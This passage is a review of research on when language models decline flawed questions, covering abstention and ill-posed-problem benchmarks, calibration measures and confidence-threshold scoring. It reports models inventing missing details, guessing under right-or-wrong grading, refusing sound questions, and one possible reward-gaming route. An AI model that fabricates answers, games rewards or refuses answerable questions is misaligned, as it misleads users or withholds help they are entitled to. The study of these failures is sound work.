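Cancer-Myth tests one kind of flawed question in one branch of medicine, while other benchmarks collect many kinds of question that a model shouldn't answer directly and count how often it declines. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, adds answerable questions for comparison, and tests 20 models. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give her dog without saying what it weighs, so any number would be a guess.

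They sorted the questions into six groups, which can overlap.

| Kind of question | Why a direct answer fails | One of the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Future events and unsolved problems |
| False premise | The question takes something false for granted | Questions built on a false statement |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Current affairs |
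| Subjective | The answer depends on a person's views | Moral dilemmas without a clear answer |
| Underspecified context | The passage or problem leaves out a needed fact | Medical questions without the patient's details |
| Underspecified intent | The user hasn't said what she means | Questions that don't name the country |

None of the 20 datasets in AbstentionBench tests whether a model notices that two groups' figures aren't comparable. The closest one consists of questions about stereotypes. Some versions of these questions leave out the fact needed for an answer, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on the stereotype. One more sentence of context would make those versions answerable. But a faulty comparison may not seem to lack any information, because the user may supply two accurate figures that two agencies produced under different rules. A model could therefore do well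 on AbstentionBench and still rank countries by Lynn's IQ figures.

### How a reply counts as an abstention

AbstentionBench counts a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know", expresses uncertainty, points out a problem with the question, or answers only part of it. Many qualified answers therefore count as abstentions.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues checked its judgements against labels they had agreed on themselves and found it 88 per cent accurate. It caught 83 per cent of the abstentions, and 86 per cent of the replies it called abstentions were correctly labelled. GPT-4o was about as accurate, but it caught fewer of the abstentions (77 per cent) and was right more often when it called a reply an abstention (96 per cent). The judge's instructions include the benchmark's own label for whether the model should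 have abstained, which could bias the judgement despite a warning that the label may be wrong.

Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrated on recall because precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets.

However, precision can stay high even when false alarms rise. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 60 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the answerable ones. It makes 300 appropriate abstentions and 15 false alarms, for a precision of 95 per cent. A new prompt then raises recall to 80 per cent and doubles the false alarms to 30, but precision falls only to 93 per cent. If only 13 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, the same change in rates would lower precision from 75 to 67 per cent.

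### Larger models and models trained to reason

Average recall ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, and recall varied even more between datasets. Models were nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions, but some almost never abstained on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1's average recall was 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion.

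Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that their developers had started from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| The same model trained to reason (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The same model trained to reason (s1.1) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

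They report an average drop of 24 per cent, the mean of falls of 20 and 28 percentage points. Relative to the models' starting rates, abstention fell by about a third. This result comes from only two pairs of models, but later work is consistent with it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. Overall, the reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered sound questions and how well they declined unanswerable ones.

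Letting models reason for longer didn't help much either. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 write longer chains of reasoning, its accuracy on mathematics and science questions rose, but its recall stayed level or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. On one set of science questions, its recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high.

A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend such a prompt as a practical aid but doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. The optimised prompts in the Cancer-Myth experiments caused many more false alarms. Kirichenko and colleagues could have missed a similar effect because they measured precision, which can stay high even when false alarms increase.

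### Ill-posed problems in mathematics

The flaws in AbstentionBench's mathematics problems are often easy to see, because for three of the datasets the researchers deleted everything before the final question. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, test whether models notice subtler flaws. While collecting new problems from mathematicians and students, they rejected some that contradicted themselves, lacked a necessary assumption or had no unique answer, and they used 99 of these for the test. The contributors presumably thought their problems were sound, so the flaws can't have been obvious to them.

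According to the paper's main text, a model gets credit only if it diagnoses the flaw instead of giving a confident answer. The detailed grading rule is looser, since the model must say that the problem is underspecified or has no well-defined answer as written, but only "ideally" explain why. A model might therefore pass by calling a problem ill-posed for the wrong reason. A refusal that doesn't address the mathematics, such as "I don't know", gets no credit.

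Son and colleagues gave each problem to each model three times. The table also shows how many of 340 hard but sound problems the models solved.

| Model | Flawed problems identified, average | Flawed problems identified at least once in three tries | Hard sound problems solved, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 60.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 26.4% |
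| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

The benchmark has only 99 problems, so GLM-5's lead over GPT-5 could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 probably isn't. GLM-5 identified nearly three quarters of the flaws in at least one try but only half in an average try, so it often called a problem ill-posed on one try and answered it on another. Someone who asks only once won't see this inconsistency.

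All 99 problems are flawed, so they can't be used to measure how often models wrongly reject sound ones. The models' scores on sound problems give only a loose upper limit. GLM-5 solved 63 per cent of an easier set of 702 problems, so it could have wrongly rejected up to 37 per cent of them.

Models that were better at mathematics weren't reliably better at detecting flaws. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of hard problems solved at least once in three tries rose steadily from 2.9 per cent in the smallest model to 15.3 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter one, but the share of flaws identified fell from 11.1 per cent to 5.1 before rising to 28.3. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned at greater length, it solved more of the hard problems (26.5 per cent, up from 18.5) but identified fewer flaws (52.5 per cent, down from 60.6).

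Developers have released much stronger models since these tests, so the ranking is a poor guide to which current assistant is best at spotting an ill-posed problem. Son and colleagues plan to add new models to their paper.

### Questions that use undefined terms

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, has results for some later models. Its questions are nonsense that sounds professional. In an invented example, a manager asks which of two hospital wards has the higher "care viscosity" and how fast each should reduce it. Nobody has defined care viscosity, so there is nothing to compare or reduce.

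The current version has 100 questions. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, Gostev has tested over 80 models from 16 providers, most at several levels of reasoning. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge or acceptance of the nonsense, and they agree about 80 per cent of the time. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also among the top scorers. It therefore grades its own replies, but its grade counts for only a third of the result.

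Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Late that year, new Claude models began to push back more than 70 per cent of the time. Not all other companies' models did the same. The May 2026 project page for petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* shows that the chat version of GPT-5.5 pushed back clearly on 34 of the 100 questions, pushed back partly on 39 and accepted the nonsense in the other 27.

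Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored near the bottom on Soohak's flawed problems, but Claude models did well on BullshitBench at about the same time. This suggests that declining to answer isn't a single skill. A model can notice that "care viscosity" is an invented phrase without being able to find a contradiction in a page of algebra. Faulty comparisons between groups may be hard for another reason, because "crime", "happiness" and "intelligence" are ordinary words and the fault is in the measurement.

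Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the scores mix a model's ability to detect nonsense with its style of reply. A model that spots the undefined term, says so briefly and then offers something useful may score lower than one that flatly refuses to engage. The concern is fair, but the critique's main statistic is weak support for it. Across models, agreement with any top scorer's grades correlates at over 0.95 with the benchmark score. If a top scorer pushes back clearly on almost every question, agreeing with its grades is almost the same as scoring well, so the correlation would be high even if the grades measured detection perfectly.

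### Why models answer anyway

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have missed the flaw, or it may have noticed the flaw and answered anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found evidence that five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters noticed and answered anyway. They used mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact or the question itself. They instructed the models in the prompt to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem was unsolvable.

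The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. At other times they repeated the same reasoning until they reached their output limit. On a problem that used the symbol ⊗ without defining it, one model repeatedly wrote that the symbol was undefined, then went back to considering whether it might be a familiar operation.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the models mid-reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been repeating itself, it said "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. When also asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, it often gave the right reason. Both results are weaker evidence than they appear, because repeated interruptions give the model several chances to succeed, and asking why a problem is unanswerable tells the model that the problem is flawed.

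Liu and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the leading question. They trained a simple classifier to tell sound problems from flawed ones using only a model's internal activity during its reasoning. For most models, the classifier was more than 80 per cent accurate by the end of the reasoning, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about whether a problem was flawed, but this doesn't show that the information affects the models' replies.

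Tsvilodub and colleagues found something similar in the text of the models' reasoning. On unanswerable questions, models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the text, then continued reasoning. They also gave a few of the questions to 83 people, who spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. All the reasoning models were worse than these people at recognising when to abstain.

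A different explanation is that the model answers a question other than the one the user asked. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this idea. A model first writes out its reasoning, and a language model then reconstructs the question from that reasoning alone. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, the system abstains.

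Suppose a user asks whether Nigerians or Swedes are happier, and the model only looks up average life ratings in its reasoning. The question reconstructed from that reasoning might be "Which country has the higher average life rating?" The mismatch with the original question would show that the model had substituted life ratings for happiness. But if the model kept using the word "happier" for the ratings, the reconstructed question would match the original and the system would miss the substitution.

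Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models on nine datasets, and their method made the best decisions about when to abstain in 33 of the 36 combinations. A decision counted as right if the system abstained when the model's answer would have been wrong, or answered when it would have been correct. With GPT-OSS-120B, 76 per cent of the method's decisions were right on average, compared with 65 per cent for the best alternative. Many of the questions were sound, so the results mostly concern catching errors. They also don't prove that misreading causes the errors, since any confused reasoning would make the question hard to reconstruct.

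Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for internal signals that lead a model to abstain. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in only one respect. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name, while the same question about "the 2006 film" is clear. Other pairs swapped a real novel for an invented one, so that the model couldn't know the answer. For each kind of pair, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity on each version and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction, a pattern of activity that they could add to the model or take away.

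Adding the ambiguity direction made a 4-billion-parameter model more likely to abstain. When asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model had confidently answered 1940, but after the change it asked which bill the user meant. Adding a direction also made the model refuse more questions that it should have answered.

The directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in that model would typically have a similarity only about 0.02 away from 0, so the two directions are related but mostly different. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to distinguish "nobody knows" from "your question has several meanings". Itai and colleagues studied only two small models, and none of their pairs involved a quantity that does not exist for one of two groups.

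### Getting models to decline

Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of open models after each stage of training. Training on example replies, and then on people's preferences between replies, mostly improved abstention. Questions with missing context were an exception, perhaps because the training data contained few of them. The last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, slightly reduced abstention. A model receives no reward for declining in that stage, so it does better to guess.

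Liu and colleagues intervened while the model was reasoning, without changing its training. When their classifier indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, they inserted an instruction to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if anything was missing. The table gives results for two of their five models on 284 flawed and 284 sound problems.

| | Declined flawed problems | Gave the right reason | Solved sound problems |
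|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, unaided | 21.1% | 19.4% | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with intervention | 73.9% | 61.9% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, unaided | 54.2% | 48.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, with intervention | 78.2% | 69.0% | 65.0% |

None of the five models lost more than 2.5 percentage points on sound problems. But the classifier was trained on other problems from the same collection, so it might do worse on flaws of a different kind.

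Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the training itself. Their reward for a reply is

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n.

Here a is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 if it doesn't, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. The last term penalises reasoning that continues after that point. Suppose a model first mentions in sentence 10 that a fact is missing, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains correctly. Its reward is 0.625, but it would have been about 0.92 if the model had stopped after sentence 12. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing fact later, but Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the models mainly shortened their reasoning instead.

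The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With the new reward, recall on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 14.7 or 17.5 percentage points (the paper gives both figures), and the reasoning became 44 per cent shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a simpler reward that penalised all long reasoning and 2 points under one that ignored length. All three rewards improved abstention, so the main benefit of the new one is that it shortens the reasoning without losing much accuracy.

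The training questions, about 60 per cent of which were unanswerable, came from the same two collections as the test questions. The prompt also warned the models that information might be missing. The gains could be smaller for an assistant that receives no such warning and whose users mostly ask sound questions. A 3-point fall in accuracy also matters more when most questions are sound. If 13 per cent of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, a 16-point rise in recall produces about 21 more appropriate abstentions, while a 3-point fall in accuracy leaves about 26 more sound questions without a correct answer.

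### Declining and diagnosing

A model can decline for a bad reason. In an early test of GPT-3, the computer scientist Ernest Davis separated two reasons for declining by telling it to reply "Yo be real" if a question was nonsense and "I don't know" if the question made sense but it didn't know the answer. When he ran some of the questions with a prompt that didn't offer "I don't know", GPT-3 still replied "Yo be real" to the same questions, but it gave wrong answers to those it had answered with "I don't know". Which questions a model declines may thus depend on the ways of declining that the prompt offers.

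Most abstention scores combine the two replies. AbstentionBench instructs its judge to accept even "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" in response to a false premise. The table shows possible replies to the question "How extraverted are you compared with the average person?" under three standards.

| Reply | Abstention in AbstentionBench | Credit under Soohak's detailed rule | Right reason |
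|---|---|---|---|
| "About average." | No | No | No |
| "I don't know." | Yes | No | No |
| "I can't say, because I don't have recent figures for people." | Yes | No | No |
| "That has no well-defined answer, because personality is a matter of opinion." | Yes | Probably | No |
| "Personality tests don't measure the same thing in language models as in people." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reply about recent figures is arguably worse than "I don't know". It implies that the comparison would be sound with newer data, so the user may look up an average for people, ask the assistant to fill in a questionnaire and compare the two numbers. The reply that calls personality a matter of opinion would also discourage her from sound comparisons between people.

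Liu and colleagues are unusual in scoring a model's reason for declining separately. With the intervention, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B declined 73.9 per cent of the flawed problems but gave a correct reason for only 61.9 per cent. The intervention had raised the refusal rate by about 53 percentage points and the rate of correct reasons by 42, so roughly a fifth of the extra refusals lacked a correct explanation. For Qwen3-14B, the share was about an eighth. The refusal rate alone therefore overstates the improvement, although most of it was real.

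The right reason for declining is probably easier to find in a spoiled mathematics problem than in a comparison between groups. If someone deletes the dog's weight from a problem, the missing weight is an obvious reason for a model to give when it declines. When asked to compare two countries whose police forces count repeated rapes differently, a cautious model can say that "definitions may vary" without knowing whether they do. AbstentionBench's judge would accept that caveat, even for two countries that use identical definitions, where it is a false alarm.

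A test of faulty comparisons could avoid this by recording the actual mismatch for each question, such as "one country counts each repeated offence and the other counts each victim", and giving credit only to replies that identify it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the reference explanations for their flawed problems. For comparisons between groups, the reference explanations should come from the agencies' own counting rules, because a language model might give the same plausible but wrong reason the test is meant to catch.

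## Grading with a confidence threshold: what calibration can and cannot show

Models often answer questions they should decline, partly because most tests give no credit for declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine simply mark each answer right or wrong. It proposes a scoring rule that makes a guess worthwhile only when the model is confident enough. The rule works well when a question has a right answer that the model may get wrong. It helps less when a question compares two groups and the model has the correct figures for both, but the comparison itself is unsound.

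### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should always guess. Even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

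Accuracy can therefore favour the less reliable of two models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy is slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

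### A penalty for errors

The proposed rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and it subtracts t/(1 − t) points for an error. Here t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only when the chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t, so a model should answer only in that case. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, and a guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average.

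| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67 per cent. The 2026 version uses 3.

No single threshold suits every question, since making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state the threshold in the prompt, so that a model can guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

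Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more on SimpleQA as the confidence threshold rose, but all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were right. Either the models overestimated their chances of being right or they didn't apply the threshold properly.

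Smaller models seem to have trouble applying a confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. A higher threshold should increase abstention, but with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models still barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right. A test that reports only how often a model abstains would not show this problem.

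A developer can instead ask the model for its confidence and have a separate program apply the threshold. The program will be consistent, but its decisions depend on the quality of the confidence figures. Moon fitted a correction to the models' figures on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another. At a threshold of 0.75, this scored worse than telling the models to answer or abstain.

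### Measuring calibration

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent. For each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

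ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so its calibration error is 0.1.

A model can have zero calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose models A and B both get 70 per cent of questions right. A gives every answer a confidence of 70 per cent. B gives 90 per cent on half the questions and 50 per cent on the other half, and its accuracy on each half matches its confidence. Both have zero calibration error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about models like A. At a threshold of 0.75, B can answer the questions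 in the first half and score an average of 0.6 points on each, while A must abstain on every question.

The Brier score does distinguish A from B. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.17. A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its actual confidence.

The Brier score is closely related to the threshold rule. An equivalent version of that rule gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

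(1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2,

where accuracy is the share of questions it would get right if it answered them all. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar result in training. The model states a confidence with each answer, and its reward is an average over many thresholds, so the prompt doesn't need to specify one.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

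Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. Some questions needed calculation or spatial reasoning, and others asked for an exact word from a well-known book. The rest were about facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The table shows results for seven of the models and a human volunteer.

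| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

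The best models' confidence was typically within 7 to 9 percentage points of their accuracy. But five of the 15 models had higher (worse) Brier scores than the roughly 0.19 someone would get by guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 per cent confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as the human volunteer, but its Brier score was twice as high. The comparison with people is weak because there was only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

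Claude Opus improved steadily from version 4.1 to 4.6, and the newest models, which the study doesn't cover, may be better. But newer models aren't always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, even though it was one of Google's more recent models at the time.

Good calibration on one test also doesn't guarantee good decisions on another. GPT-5 did fairly well here but scored below zero under the threshold rule on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA questions were different, and GPT-5 had to act on its confidence instead of stating it.

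Every question in ConfidenceBench has a right answer, including the one about the kiosk. The results therefore don't show whether a model can tell when a comparison is unsound.

### Confidence in a figure and confidence in a comparison

In the earlier invented example, two countries report 31 and 51 young offenders per thousand but count different age groups. A user asks where young people offend more. The assistant is 95 per cent sure that it has copied the two rates correctly and 90 per cent sure that they aren't comparable.

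The assistant should be much less sure of the answer to the user's question. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rates are comparable, in which case the second country's young people offend more. If the rates aren't comparable and the assistant has no other evidence, it might put the chance that they offend more at 50 per cent. Its overall confidence is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent.

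| Claim | Confidence | Expected score at a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The published rates are 31 and 51 per thousand | 95% | 0.8 |
| The two rates are not comparable | 90% | 0.6 |
| Young people offend more in the second country | 55% | −0.8 |

An assistant that applied the threshold to each claim separately would make the first two claims and leave out the third, giving a sensible qualified answer. If it gives only one confidence figure, the user may attach it to the wrong claim. A user could read "The second country, 95 per cent confident" as a statement about young people's behaviour, when the 95 per cent is the assistant's confidence that it copied the numbers correctly from a yearbook.

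Calibration tests won't detect this error if their answer key consists of published figures. Suppose a benchmark used Lynn's national IQs as its key. A model that was 95 per cent confident in every answer and matched 95 of 100 figures would have a calibration error of zero, even though it might tell users that the average IQ in Sierra Leone is 45.07.

Researchers could check whether a model is right nine times out of ten when it rates a comparison as 90 per cent likely to be unsound, if they had an answer key that recorded the actual mismatches. A test of abstention needs the same kind of key. Such a key would be hard to write for the World Values Survey, because experts disagree about what makes its scores comparable.

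Asking the model the same question several times doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers often treat agreement among the replies as a sign of confidence, and disagreement exposes many invented details, such as the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer twice and abstain if the replies were inconsistent, which reduced errors in all four. But a model that has learned 45.07 from many web pages may well give it ten times out of ten, so agreement would suggest complete confidence in a figure that nobody should use.

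### Doubt about the question and doubt about the answer

A model can be unsure what a question means, or unsure of the answer once the meaning is clear. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, call these denotational and epistemic uncertainty. If q is the question, d a possible meaning and a an answer, then

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q),

where the sum runs over all the possible meanings. Suppose someone asks when the television series *The Office* ended. A model thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the user means the American version, and it is 95 per cent sure that this version ended in 2013. Its confidence in "2013" is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, if it gives that date no chance for any other version. Another model might be certain which version the user means but only 76 per cent sure of the date. The first should ask which version the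 user means or name the one it has assumed, while the second should look up the date.

A single confidence score doesn't distinguish doubt about what a question means from doubt about its answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that ordinary uncertainty scores can wrongly predict errors on ambiguous questions because they combine the two.

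Cole and colleagues had Google's PaLM write out an interpretation of each question before answering it. They sampled ten replies and used the number that gave the model's main answer as a measure of confidence. On a set that included many ambiguous questions, PaLM was 80 per cent accurate on the 26 per cent of questions where this measure was highest. When they used the model's own probabilities instead, they could keep only 17 per cent of the questions at the same accuracy. But none of their methods was very good at detecting ambiguity itself. The best was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for calling every question ambiguous.

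*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure a question's ambiguity without using answers to it. A model lists possible clarifications of the question, groups those that mean the same thing, and estimates how likely each meaning is. The ambiguity score is the entropy of these probabilities, which is zero when there is only one meaning and highest when several are equally likely.

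Ignoring the answers made sense because a model that knows only when the American series ended may give 2013 for the British one too, and the matching answers would hide the ambiguity. Similarly, an assistant that knows only one crime figure could repeat it under every definition of the crime.

But detection is still weak. Given one ambiguous and one clear question, the method scores the ambiguous one higher about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the best method that used answers and 50 per cent for guessing.

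An ambiguity may make no difference to the immediate answer, as with the comparison of wealth between Switzerland and Malawi. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. They argue that the difference between the two measures may still matter later in the conversation.

Neither approach covers a question for which no common quantity exists. Cole and colleagues' formula adds up the answers under each meaning, and if no meaning applies to both groups, there are no correct answers to add. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous questions don't fit their definition of an error, because whether a reply is right can depend on what the user meant.

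A developer can limit false alarms without listing every way a question might be flawed. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) count phrases such as "without the details" in a model's written reasoning and stop the model when these become unusually frequent. They set the limit using only sound problems. With 99 of them, for example, they would record the highest frequency of such phrases in each and set the limit at the 95th lowest value. A new sound problem of the same kind then has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit.

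The same method could use valid comparisons between groups. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a model that never expressed doubt about a faulty comparison would still answer.

### Three replies to a question with several definitions

Suppose a user asks for a country's unemployment rate, and the rate is 4 per cent if it includes only people who are looking for work, but 7 per cent if it also includes people who have given up looking or who want more hours. An assistant could say "between 4 and 7 per cent", give each figure with its definition, or give no number.

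The interval suggests that there is one true rate, which nobody has measured precisely. A reader might reasonably guess 5.5 per cent, which is wrong under both definitions, and might expect better data to narrow the range. An interval is accurate when the definition is settled but the value is uncertain. It is also good enough if the user only has a question whose answer is the same across the whole range, such as whether unemployment is below 10 per cent.

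Statisticians often score an interval by adding its width to a penalty for missing the true value, so lower scores are better. For a 90 per cent interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which it misses. "Between 4 and 7" scores 3 points under either definition. If the statistics office knows each figure to within 0.2 points, separate intervals for the two definitions score 0.4 points each. The worst choice is to give "3.8 to 4.2" without naming a definition, because it scores 56.4 points if the user meant the broader one.

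Giving one answer per definition is accurate when each definition applies and the assistant knows the figures. A grader can apply the threshold rule to each answer separately. At a threshold of 0.75, an assistant that is 95 per cent sure of the first figure and 60 per cent sure of the second should give the first and say that it doesn't know the second. Its expected score would then be 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 if it gave both.

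The grader also has to check that each figure matches its own definition. Cole and colleagues scored answers in two ways. Under loose scoring, an answer could match any meaning of the question, while under strict scoring it had to match the meaning given in the model's output. On questions whose answers depend on the date, PaLM's accuracy was 36 per cent under loose scoring and 29 per cent under strict scoring. Strict scoring is better here, because "7 per cent of people are looking for work" is false even if 7 per cent is the correct figure for something else.

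Giving no number is accurate when the assistant doesn't know any of the figures, or when the question compares groups and no definition applies to both. In the unemployment example, an assistant that gave no number would withhold two good figures. The threshold rule gives every abstention 0 points, so "it depends how you define it" never loses points, even when the definition makes no difference.

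A test of comparisons could instead treat an objection as an answer. At a threshold of 0.75, "these figures are not comparable" would score 1 if true and −3 if false, while "I don't know" would still score 0. An assistant would then expect to gain from objecting only if it was more than 75 per cent sure that the objection was correct. If it was only 60 per cent sure that two crime rates weren't comparable, it should report both rates and say what it couldn't check.

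## City service records and official statistics: full answers, qualified answers and refusals

An assistant that compares two countries has to find the right figures before it can judge whether they are comparable. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) asked ChatGPT and other tools for the growth rates of the G7, seven large rich economies, for each year from 2018 to 2025, and named the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* as the source. According to the blog Conversable Economist, they entered the request ten times in one conversation, ten times in separate conversations, and five times with a copy of the publication loaded.

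ChatGPT was correct 34 per cent of the time in the single conversation, 17 per cent in the separate conversations and 14 per cent with the publication loaded. These percentages probably refer to individual figures, because ten replies each marked right or wrong couldn't produce a score of 34 per cent. If so, tables from new conversations averaged about 10 correct figures out of 56. Five tries are too few to show that loading the publication reduced accuracy, but it clearly didn't fix the errors.

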